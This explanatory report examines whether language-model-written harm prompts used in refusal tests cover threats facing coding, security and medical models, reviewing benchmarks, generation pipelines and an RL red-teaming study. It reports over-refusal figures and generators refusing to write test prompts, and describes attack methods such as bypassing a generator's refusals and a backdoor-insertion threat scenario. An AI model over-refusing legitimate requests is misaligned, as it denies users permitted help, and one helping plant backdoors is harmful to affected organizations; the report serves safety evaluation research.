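# Do Model-Generated Harm Prompts Cover the Threats Relevant to Specialist Models?

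## What are harm prompts, specialist models and threat models?

A harm prompt is a request for harmful help that testers send to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see whether the model refuses. Developers train their models to decline requests for help with weapons, fraud or malicious software. To check that the training worked, they send the model a collection of harm prompts, called a prompt set, and count the refusals. Writing the prompts takes skill and time. An expert can spend hours finding a single weakness, according to *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a prompt set of the same name. Developers therefore often have a second language model, the generator, write the prompts.

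Many prompt sets start from a broad list of harms, such as a chatbot's usage policy. That suits a chatbot, which may receive almost any request. It may not suit a model built only to write software, find security flaws or summarize patient records, because the worst misuse of such a model may not be on a chatbot's list. Finding out whether model-generated prompts cover those threats requires separating a few easily confused ideas, starting with the test itself.

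### A refusal test from start to finish

A current example is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched on December 1, 2026 and described in *Toward a safer future*. The index pools five prompt sets. The company adapted four from public sets (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and built the fifth to test whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get around refusals.

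Artificial Analysis sends prompts to proprietary models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, locally and without a safety filter, since a motivated attacker could do the same. Scores for the two kinds of model therefore measure slightly different things, because a proprietary model's refusal might come from a filter in front of it rather than from the model itself.

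After the model responds, the tester must decide whether the response counts as a refusal. A crude method is to search for stock phrases such as "sorry". Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* page, which hosts a sample of results from that set, labels responses this way. Knight and colleagues consider the method brittle, because a model can refuse in its first paragraph and comply in its second. For FORTRESS, they had experts write four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt about whether the response would give a malicious person something useful that isn't easy to find elsewhere. A panel of judge models (language models that label prompts or score responses) then answers the questions. The panel in *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a related test, has three judge models from different developers and decides each answer by majority vote.

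The refusal rate is the share of harm prompts that the model declines. If it declines 180 out of 200, the rate is 90%. A model that refused everything would score 100% but be useless, so Artificial Analysis also sends harmless requests about the same types of harm and records how often the model answers them. These requests detect over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. The index score is a mean of the two rates that gives more weight to refusals.

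Knight and colleagues' mid-2025 results show why both halves are needed. They scored models from 0 to 100 on the risk in their responses to harm prompts and, separately, on over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the models they tested, 14.09, and the highest over-refusal score, 21.8. DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse pattern, scoring 78.05 for risk and 0.06 for over-refusal.

A refusal rate also depends a good deal on the test procedure. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page describes two ways of running HarmBench, a widely used prompt set. The original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to each request and uses one judge model. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends each request unmodified and uses a different judge. Both produce a "HarmBench score", but there is no reason to expect the two scores to agree.

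Safety scores can vary even when the test procedure is fixed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts through many versions of two small models. Their judge model had agreed well with human annotators in earlier work (0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Yet in the most extreme case, copies of one model that differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the chance events in training, complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. That range amounts to about 40 prompts, so a gap of a few percentage points between two models on a test of this size may mean very little.

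### Specialist models

A specialist model is one that a developer has trained, fine-tuned or deployed mainly for one field. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Coding models write and edit software. Some work as coding agents, which read files, run commands and change a program over many steps with little supervision. Security models help defenders find flaws in software, sort alerts or take apart malicious programs. Developers also fine-tune models for professions such as medicine, law or finance. In December 2026 NVIDIA announced open models for financial services and healthcare, among other fields. The same month, Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) described a commercial service that turns general-purpose models into specialists for businesses and government agencies.

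The definition includes the word "deployed" because a general model can become a specialist through use alone, as when a company puts one inside a code editor and uses it for nothing else. Its refusal training stays intact, but the requests it receives and what it can access have changed. Fine-tuning also changes the model itself, and it can weaken refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Fraser and colleagues found more compliance with harmful requests in every combination of model and data they tried. When they retrained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, most of the increase disappeared, which suggests that the cause was mainly the content of the new answers rather than the training process. They used small models and general instruction data, so their results are a reason for caution about fine-tuning in general but don't show how much safety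 a particular medical or coding model has lost.

### Threat models

A threat model is a structured account of who might misuse a system, for what purpose, by what route and with what damage. For example, an engineer might want to keep access to a company's systems after leaving for a competitor. Before leaving, the engineer could ask the company's coding assistant to add a backdoor as part of a routine software change, which would harm the company and the customers whose data it holds.

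Changing one part can produce a different threat. If the actor is instead a volunteer who contributes to a free software library, the damage reaches every organization that builds its products on that library. This is a threat to the software supply chain, the outside components that developers use to build their programs. A tester would learn little about either case from a prompt that bluntly asks for a computer virus, because both actors would ask for something that looks much like the assistant's daily work.

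Threat models also affect how testers should judge a response. Knight and colleagues argue that an evaluator has to consider how much a response adds to what a malicious user could already do, not just whether it contains dangerous information. A crude judge may count both a paragraph of textbook chemistry and a working plan as "compliance".

They also help clear up a common confusion in the literature on code. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of thirteen prompt sets about malicious code, Young and Moody (2026) separate refusal tests from tests of whether ordinary requests yield insecure code. In a refusal test, the user wants malicious software and the tester records whether the model declines. In an insecure-code test, the user is an honest programmer who wants, say, a login page, and the tester inspects the model's code for flaws that an attacker could exploit.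 This second test also involves a threat, but the user means no harm, so the model should write good code and a refusal would be a failure.

Young and Moody report that a substantial fraction of benchmarks with "code security" in their descriptions, including CodeSecEval and SecRepoBench, test for insecure code. We therefore can't tell from a high refusal rate whether a coding model's everyday output is safe to install, or from clean everyday output whether the model would help a criminal. The Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) measures skill, specifically how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities, so a model could do well on it and still help anyone who asks for an attack.

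### Diversity and coverage

Diversity is how much the prompts in a set differ from one another. Coverage is the share of threats on a stated list that the set tests. The two are easy to confuse because a varied set of prompts looks thorough.

Suppose a threat model for a coding assistant lists ten threats. One tester has 100 prompts that vary in length, tone, programming language and cover story but concern only three of the threats. Another has ten plain prompts, nearly identical in wording, one for each threat. The first set would probably score higher on any measure of diversity that compares texts, but it covers 30% of the threats, while the second covers all of them.

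Suppose a model declines all 100 of the varied prompts. Its measured refusal rate is 100%, but the tester still knows nothing about how it responds to seven of the ten threats. If each threat counts equally, the model's true refusal rate across the list could be anywhere from about 30% to 100%. The plain set has only one prompt per threat, so a model that complies with half of all requests of some kind has an even chance of looking perfectly safe on that kind. A good set needs several different prompts for each threat, so diversity is useful, but only if the set covers the whole list.

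Coverage also has meaning only relative to a specific list of threats. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs a well-known safety benchmark, warns in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that the benchmark tests only the hazards in its own standard, using artificial single prompts. Elsewhere, MLCommons adds that a good result shows only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

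Artificial Analysis and its partners based the Safety Index on a taxonomy of five areas of risk: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves for later both data protection and "malicious tool calls", which are harmful actions that a model takes through the software it controls. This is a sensible way to start a general index, but a coding agent does most of its work through tool calls, so a buyer who chose one by its Safety Index score would be relying on a test that doesn't yet cover them.

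### Who wrote the prompts, and from what list?

A prompt set may miss a threat because of its writer (a person or a generator) or because of the list of harms the writer worked from. A general set starts from a broad list of harms, and a domain set starts from the harms of one field. The writer and the list can vary independently, and prompt sets exist for all four combinations.

| | People wrote the prompts | A language model wrote the prompts |
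|---|---|---|
| **General list** | *HarmBench* | Aymara AI's set, in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* |
| **Domain list** | FORTRESS, by Knight and colleagues (national security) | CySecBench, in the review by Young and Moody (cybersecurity) |

*HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviors across many categories, largely written by people. The Aymara set comes from a commercial tool that turns written safety policies into prompts and scores the responses with an AI rater. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports the results of running the tool on 20 models in ten areas of safety. A hospital or a software company could in principle supply its own policy and get prompts for its own domain. CySecBench is the largest of the thirteen sets in the review, with 12,662 prompts about cyberattacks.

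The boundaries between these categories are less clear than a table suggests. FORTRESS uses only prompts written by people, but those people probed several leading models while they worked. SORRY-Bench was made with a mixture of automatic and manual methods, according to Fraser and colleagues. General lists also differ from one another. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks into violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Malicious software is not one of the six headings, but HarmBench, one of the five benchmarks it combines, includes cybercrime, so a list's headings are a poor guide to what its prompts test.

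A domain set also doesn't help much outside its own domain. Knight and colleagues deliberately left offensive cyber operations out of FORTRESS, partly because they could not find an objective threshold for risk that a machine could apply. If a security company tested its model with FORTRESS, the prompts would be expert and the rubrics careful, but they would cover almost none of the model's domain.

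If a coding model passes HarmBench and then helps with a supply-chain attack, the test has missed something important. No generator was involved in HarmBench, so the more likely cause is the list of threats its prompts were written from. A weakness in general prompt sets therefore does not necessarily mean that generated sets share it. Comparing HarmBench with CySecBench, for example, cannot separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the threat list, because the two sets differ in both. A fair experiment would give people and a generator the same list of threats, ask each for the same number of prompts, and compare what they produce.

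## How do language models write harm prompts, and what limits what they write?

Developers usually make a generated prompt set in six steps. They list harm categories, collect a few examples or key terms for each, have a generator write prompts from these, filter out unsuitable prompts, remove duplicates and label the rest. A threat can drop out at any step. The finished set contains only the remaining prompts, so missing threats are hard to notice without checking how the set was made.

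### The first generated tests

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, were among the first to have a model write tests on a large scale. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) Their main argument was that paying people to write test cases by hand is expensive, so developers end up with few cases and miss failures. The team had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, write half a million questions that might open a conversation. They put the questions to a chatbot built on the same model, and a trained classifier flagged the replies to 18,444 of them, about 3.7%, as offensive.

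Few of those questions were offensive in themselves, so they weren't harm prompts in the strict sense. But later pipelines kept the arrangement where one model writes, a second responds and a third judges, and they inherited its weaknesses. Perez and colleagues warned that a generator picks up biases from its training data and so writes more about some topics than others. Their remedy was to generate hundreds of thousands of questions, which made rare topics more likely to appear. They also warned that a biased classifier can miss whole kinds of failure, and that a clean result is evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases". Most later sets have only hundreds or thousands of prompts, so their makers can't rely on volume in the same way.

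AdvBench, one of the most widely reused sets, came out the following year. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to measure how well an automated attack worked. Other researchers reuse one part of it, a list of harmful instructions (520 in the released version) on themes such as cybercrime, misinformation and threats.

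Sources disagree about who wrote AdvBench's instructions. Young and Moody class the set as handcrafted in their review of malicious-code sets. But according to the original paper's appendix, the researchers wrote 50 harmful instructions as examples, and an uncensored version of Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, wrote the prompts from them. The original paper is the better source on its own methods, so AdvBench belongs with the generated sets. A researcher who relied on the review would attribute AdvBench's faults to human writers, which would distort any comparison between human writers and generators.

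### The category list and the seeds

The category list determines which topics can appear. Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos (2025) used a model to build even this list for *CySecBench*. They asked OpenAI's o1-mini for an exhaustive list of terms associated with cyberattacks, got 657, and sorted them into ten types, including attacks on cloud services, industrial control systems, hardware and web applications. If o1-mini left out a kind of attack, the set probably has no prompts about it, however many the model that writes the prompts produces. None of the ten headings is about the software supply chain, although a few of the cloud prompts concern tampered components.

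Medical prompt sets can start from the profession's written codes of ethics. *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used the American Medical Association's nine Principles of Medical Ethics. These are broad (one says that a physician shall support access to medical care for all people), and because they describe how doctors should behave, they don't fit misuse by others, such as a billing company, very well. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) used 67 detailed guidelines from the Japan Medical Association, which give the generator less freedom to produce only the most obvious violation of each principle. A few newer pipelines go further and start from structured knowledge of a field.

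General lists are uneven as well. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts of ten earlier sets into 44 topics and found more than three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. To choose the topics, they merged the lists behind the earlier sets, had GPT-4 sort the prompts, and had four of the researchers review every prompt that fitted nowhere. This careful procedure can find a topic that no earlier list had named, but only if somebody had already written a prompt about it. Two of the 44 topics concern hacking and malicious code.

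Seeds further limit what a model writes. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of prompts about malicious code built from 387 short seed phrases, each with a definition and real examples, across 13 categories of malicious software. A locally run model wrote one to five prompts from each seed, for a total of 1,821 single-message prompts. The definitions and examples probably kept the model closer to real malware than category names alone would have. But the set can't contain many more than 387 distinct ideas, however much the wording varies. The categories also describe only what the software does, so a category such as "backdoor" doesn't specify who is asking or why.

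### A generator that refuses, or doesn't know enough

A request to write harm prompts looks harmful itself, so a model may refuse it. Han and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to write half of their 1,800 medical requests and Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open-weight model, to write the other half. GPT-4 complied, but Llama-2 refused until the researchers used a known automated attack on it.

The choice of generator affected the results. GPT-4's requests contained more medical jargon, and the tested models complied with them more. On a scale from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), the average scores of specialist medical models ranged from 1.90 to 2.98 on GPT-4's half of the requests and from 1.36 to 2.11 on Llama-2's, though both halves came from the same nine principles. Using only Llama-2 would have made the medical models look noticeably safer. Han and colleagues suggest that the jargon caused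 the gap. That is plausible, but only one half came from a model under attack, so the requests may differ in other ways too.

Other teams use a generator that doesn't refuse. AdvBench came from an uncensored model. In their survey of earlier sets, Xie and colleagues list two more, MaliciousInstruct and the much larger SALAD-Bench, whose makers disabled or bypassed their models' refusals. The models that comply most readily may not be the ones that know the field best. When Wahréus and colleagues tried to use o1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to improve prompts drafted by the much older GPT-3.5-turbo, the service often returned errors because the material conflicted with OpenAI's policies.

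Some of those drafts were harmless and others made no sense. One was a question about how to break into a system with a type of attack that can only knock a service offline. A person who knew the subject wouldn't ask that, so a model's refusal to help with it is little evidence of how the model would respond to a competent attacker. A generator can therefore fail to cover a threat even when it agrees to write the prompt, because the prompt may be too mild or too confused to test that threat.

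### Filters keep what looks harmful

Filtering can discard a large share of generated prompts, as CySecBench shows. Wahréus and colleagues requested 50 prompts per term, or 32,850 in total. They removed prompts that contained words or phrases typical of harmless content, searched the remainder for more such words, and repeated the filter 20 times. A judge model then classified 19,512 prompts as malicious or not. A second model rewrote the malicious ones to make them clearer, and the judge checked the rewritten versions. The final set has 12,662 prompts, about 39% of the number requested.

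Many of the discarded prompts were presumably useless, but this kind of filter keeps a prompt only if a judge model recognizes it as malicious. A keyword filter that removes harmless-sounding prompts would probably discard a request like the departing engineer's, and a rewriting step that makes the bad intent clearer would turn it into a different and easier test.

Other sets lost very different shares of their prompts at this step. *JMedEthicBench* used five models to write 3,350 requests and kept 1,935, dropping 42%. Zhou and colleagues had a model sort MOCHA's prompts into benign, suspicious and malicious, and removed only one prompt. They take this as a sign that their generator was precise, but it could also mean that the generator and the judge shared a narrow concept of a malicious request. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of rejections.

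### Duplicates and labels

Developers remove duplicates using some measure of similarity, but wording is a poor guide to the threat behind a prompt. A strict rule can therefore delete the only prompt about some threat, while a loose rule leaves redundant prompts. AdvBench seems to have had too few duplicates removed. *Intent Laundering* (2026), an audit of safety datasets, found that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to others in the set, so its 520 prompts test far fewer than 520 intentions. After Xie and colleagues removed duplicates and poor prompts from the material of the ten earlier sets, many of their 44 topics had fewer than the ten prompts they needed, so they wrote new ones. A team without time to do this would have had to publish an uneven set or drop the topics with too few prompts.

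Labels determine which prompts later researchers use. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, pooled prompts from four public sets, including AdvBench and CySecBench. To separate requests for working code from requests for knowledge, they first kept only prompts phrased as commands to produce code, which removed requests phrased as questions. Five judge models then labelled the remaining 3,133 prompts, and each prompt received the majority label.

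The judges agreed well. They were unanimous on 69.3% of the prompts, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.876, where 1 is perfect. Five judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so Young and Moody's report that every prompt reached one, and that none had to be excluded as ambiguous, adds no information. The agreement figure is more informative, and it is unusual to have one. Young and Moody found that none of the 13 malicious-code sets in their review reported a comparable figure for its labels of which responses were refusals.

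### What the human checks can find

People do check generated prompts before release. Zhou and colleagues read just over 100 of MOCHA's 1,821 single-message prompts, about 6%, to confirm that the intent was malicious. Han and colleagues did more, inspecting their requests by hand, editing the inadequate ones, and then asking 25 doctors to review 25 randomly chosen requests each. The doctors identified which, if any, of the nine principles each request violated. They confirmed that the requests were violations and that all nine principles were represented.

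These samples are small, but the bigger limitation is that the checkers only judge whether each request belongs in the set. A doctor who reads 25 requests can't tell from them which threats are missing, and wasn't asked to. To find missing threats, a developer would have to get experts to list the misuses they worry about before they see any prompts, and then search the set for each one. Reading more prompts would improve the estimate of how many are bad, but it wouldn't reveal missing threats.

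### AILuminate and its suppliers

MLCommons bought the prompts for AILuminate, its benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, from outside suppliers. It invited six organizations to submit full proposals, scored them on criteria such as expertise and cost, and chose three (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The suppliers contributed roughly equal shares of 24,000 English prompts, spread evenly over 12 categories of hazard. Each prompt had to be new, or a real variation on a new seed. Using several suppliers should reduce the influence of any one writer's habits, which is harder to do with a single generator.

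Language models may still have written some of these prompts. Suppliers could use a model as long as they recorded, for each prompt, whether a model had generated or translated any part of it. MLCommons therefore has a common list of hazards and a record of how each prompt was written, which is much of what a fair comparison between human and model writers needs.

MLCommons then checked the prompts for realism, variety of meaning and coverage of the hazards, and found that all three suppliers generally met its standards. To check realism, 15 volunteers each read 30 to 50 prompts, for a total of 450 to 750 readings. That is enough to identify a supplier whose prompts were often unrealistic, but it is few for any single hazard category, because the samples included four languages. If the readings were spread evenly, each hazard in each language got about 9 to 16.

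MLCommons checked coverage against its own 12 hazards. Cybercrime appears only as one of six groups of examples under nonviolent crimes, alongside groups such as drug crimes and property crimes, so a supplier could fill that category with few prompts about computers. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that neither of the benchmark's two imagined users is an expert attacker. MLCommons' checks support the claim that the prompts are realistic and spread over the stated hazards, but a company with a coding agent would learn very little from them about the threats it faces.

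### Why developers use generated sets anyway

The strongest argument for generated sets is their low cost. Filtering 19,512 prompts with a model for CySecBench cost $8.32, or about 0.04 cents each. Wahréus and colleagues estimated that refining the finished set with the more expensive o1 would have cost just over $2,000, or about 17 cents a prompt. Paying an expert to write a prompt costs far more, although the expert's prompt may be far more informative.

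Generating prompts with a model costs little, so test sets can be large, and larger sets measure refusal rates more precisely. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per topic, so a single changed response moves a topic's refusal rate by ten percentage points. The smallest category in CySecBench has 741 prompts, enough to compare two models with some confidence if the prompts aren't mostly restatements of one another. But the savings apply mainly to writing more prompts under existing headings, because a person or model still has to identify any heading that is missing.

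Generated sets are also easier to reproduce and adapt. A team can publish its category list, instructions and filters for another team to rerun or criticize, which is harder to do with the judgment of hired writers. Wahréus and colleagues suggest that hospitals or banks could reuse the method by starting from the vocabulary of their own fields. Repeating the process exactly requires the same models to still be available, and even then random sampling would produce somewhat different prompts.

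Replacing prompts matters because public ones end up in training data, sometimes by design. MOCHA includes 10,084 examples intended for training models to refuse, and Han and colleagues set aside half of MedSafetyBench for the same purpose. A model trained on a set of prompts may do well on that set without being safer elsewhere. MLCommons guards against this by keeping its official prompts secret and holding others in reserve. A developer with a working pipeline can generate a new batch, and Perez and colleagues found that directing their generator at a new behavior usually took only a few minutes. But if the new batch comes from the same list and the same generator, the prompts will be worded differently and still miss the same threats.

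Finally, generating prompts with a model spares people some unpleasant work. AILuminate needed 2,000 prompts about child sexual exploitation and another 2,000 about suicide and self-harm, and anyone who writes such prompts has to dwell on each one. A model can do the writing, but people still have to inspect at least a sample of the prompts and sometimes repair them.

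## Do model-generated harm prompts collapse onto a few themes?

Generators tend to repeat themselves for two reasons. A language model that answers the same request many times keeps returning to its most typical answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a generator for prompts that succeed, so the generator learns to repeat what worked before. Either process can lead to diversity collapse, in which a generator's prompts become increasingly alike. Whether the prompts also collapse onto a few topics is harder to establish, because most researchers have measured how similar the prompts are to one another, not which topics they leave out.

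### How researchers measure sameness

The simplest measures count shared words. Self-BLEU, for example, measures how many short runs of words each text shares with the rest of the set. A generator can score well on it just by using synonyms, so most recent studies use embeddings instead. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, as vectors, point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

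Neither kind of measure counts topics, so fifty varied prompts about phishing could score well on both. To count topics, researchers use a classifier or a judge model to assign each prompt to a category, then count how many categories the set covers. This count depends on the category list, but it is the only one of these measures that can show a whole subject is missing.

### Typical answers from repeated sampling

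The best-known evidence on repeated sampling comes from ordinary requests, not harm prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests like those people send to chatbots, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

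That contrast overstates the problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that two answers to the same request share a topic, format and tone, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Using the original models' answers, the team compared only pairs that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs, depending on how the team identified ideas, still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas, so the excess is real, but a similarity of 0.8 is weak evidence that two texts express the same idea.

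Neither team had a usable human comparison, so people, like the models, might compare time to a river more often than to anything else. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of answers from paid volunteers but discarded it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Some answers offered several comparisons, but none of the other 36 comparisons appeared in more than 18.4% of answers, and 23 of them appeared fewer than seven times each. If harm prompts follow the same pattern, most prompts in a large generated set would share one theme, and many other themes would appear only once or twice. Generating more prompts, as Perez and colleagues did, would eventually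 turn up rare themes, but most of the additional prompts would repeat the common one.

Much of the variety in the metaphors came from answers that offered a list. Schaeffer and colleagues measured variety with an "effective number" of metaphors, which accounts for how common each one is. An effective number of 3 means as much variety as three equally common metaphors. It was 6.2 across all the answers, but only 1.9 across the 617 that gave a single metaphor. A developer may therefore get more themes by asking a generator for 20 different ideas at once than by asking for one idea 20 times.

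One cause of the repetition seems to be that developers train chatbots to give the kinds of answers people prefer when choosing between pairs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes a finding by Zhang and colleagues that people tend to choose the answer the model was already more likely to give, even when both are equally correct. Training on those choices makes conventional answers even more common. Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, then drawing from that list.

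The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers, on simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and Verbalized Sampling covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the plain request covered 92.4% and Verbalized Sampling 93.8%. Most of the benefit probably comes from having the model write a list, because each new answer can then depend on the earlier ones.

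Repetition also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, on some tasks, some models' outputs vary more than the human data they should match. A developer can't know whether a particular generator has collapsed without measuring its output.

### More varied wording without more ideas

Telling a generator to be more original is easy and raises diversity scores, but it may not add many ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 12 topics and 15 models. One rewording, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised effective rank from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models' answers. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the embeddings vary in.

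The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the share it could not classify roughly doubled, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. If a team gave its generator a similar instruction, its diversity score could almost triple while the number of distinct threats stayed nearly the same.

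Repetitive wording is easier to see in public prompt sets. *Intent Laundering*, the audit that found many near-duplicates in AdvBench, also found that widely used sets rely heavily on words with obviously bad connotations. People who intend harm have good reason to avoid those words. Models that seemed reasonably safe on the original prompts did much worse when the wording was less conspicuous, so stereotyped wording can inflate a refusal rate.

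Repeated sampling may not explain all of this. AdvBench's generator worked from examples that researchers had written, and these may already have been stereotyped. An audit of the finished set can show that the prompts are alike, but not how much of the similarity comes from the generator, the seed examples or the filters.

### Would a second generator help?

If every model returned to the same themes, a developer would gain little from adding a second generator. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers, and warned that combining models may not produce real variety. But Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, so the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range is unremarkable. The count of river metaphors is better evidence of shared habits, because the 15 models came from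 three companies.

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study of harmful material, although it examines harmful texts that models produced, not the prompts that testers send. It sorts 80,539 such texts from 23 models into 57 kinds of harm and compares the models using MAUVE, a score that approaches 1 as two collections of text become indistinguishable. Three capable models from different companies, DeepSeek, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-2.6, scored between 0.50 and 0.66 with one another, which suggests that their texts had a good deal in common but were far from interchangeable.

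Ma and colleagues also tested whether a model runs out of topics by having DeepSeek-V4-Flash produce more than 5,000 texts within one kind of hate speech. New topics appeared quickly at first but rarely after about 3,000 texts, and later ones mostly recombined earlier themes. When they grouped the topics found across all 23 models, no model covered more than half of the groups. Different models missed different groups, so adding a second generator would help somewhat.

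In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.5 list 100 topics that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had not reached, then asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write about each. It produced a valid text for all 100, so it could write about topics it had not come up with unprompted. If generators of harm prompts behave the same way, a developer would gain more from a longer list of threats than from further sampling.

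There are two reasons to be careful with this inference. The experiment covered only hate speech, where a new topic often means a new target group. In software security, a new topic may require technical knowledge that the generator lacks. The study's software also blocked the model from reusing category labels and prompted it to change direction when its texts became too similar. Without that help, a generator might run out of new topics well before 3,000 texts.

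More capable models produced more varied material. Across the models, Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between diversity and a public ranking of general ability. In the Qwen 3.5 family, diversity rose from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the largest, on a scale that combines variety in wording, meaning and topics. This is encouraging for developers who can use a strong generator, but many can't because strong models often refuse to write harm prompts.

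### Rewarding a generator for success

Reinforcement learning encourages repetition more directly. Each time a prompt draws a harmful response from the target model, the generator receives a reward and becomes more likely to write similar prompts.

Tava (2026) tracked the narrowing step by step in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The generator was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a smaller model. Each round gave the generator two training updates, then trained the target to refuse some of the prompts that had succeeded. Tava ran 12 rounds (24 generator updates) and repeated the whole procedure three times with different random seeds.

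For each update, the generator wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests from AdvBench. A prompt earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The training algorithm then subtracted the average reward for the group of 16 from each reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 succeeded, the average would be 0.25, each success would get a score of about +1.7, and each failure about −0.6. Nothing in the reward favors variety, so a near-copy of another successful prompt gets the same +1.7 as a completely new idea.

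To measure what happened to diversity, Tava set aside 26 other requests from AdvBench. After every update, the generator wrote eight prompts for each one, and Tava calculated the average cosine distance between those eight. One request had too few usable prompts before training, which left 25. Tava's measure, Attack Diversity Retention, compares the distances after a given number of updates, u, with the distances before any training:

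Attack Diversity Retention = Σ d_b(u) ÷ Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b is the average distance between the prompts for request b, and the sums run over all requests. A value of 1 means the prompts are as spread out as they were at the start, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 before training to 0.137 after the last update. Both sums cover the same requests, so the ratio of the sums equals the ratio of the averages, which is 0.137 ÷ 0.228 = 0.60.

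Tava also drew a separate batch of prompts at the end of rounds 4, 8 and 12, and the table gives the results. The success figures are the share of requests for which the first prompt worked against the target as it was before any training.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
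| Retention after round 12, comparing prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The generators became much more successful but lost 37% to 39% of their spread. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed this loss.

Diversity rose before it fell. In the first run, retention rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates. Perhaps the untrained generator, which almost never succeeded, had to move away from its usual prompts before it found something worth repeating. A developer who checked diversity only in the first few updates could have concluded that training increased it.

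### How solid is Tava's result?

Tava decided when to stop training partly based on the results. Before training, he had decided to call the loss of diversity established only if retention and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the generator remained effective. None of the six checks at rounds 4 and 8 met this criterion. After update 22, all three runs had intervals below 0.75, and Tava, also considering the budget, chose to end training with the checks at round 12. All three runs met the criterion at that round.

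This matters because retention moved up and down. In the first run, it was 0.66 after update 16, 0.83 after update 18 and 0.64 after update 24. Stopping soon after a low reading probably makes the final value somewhat too low. The last batch of prompts was also not a fully independent check, since 47% to 74% of its texts had appeared in the previous batch. Tava reports this and treats the intervals as descriptive.

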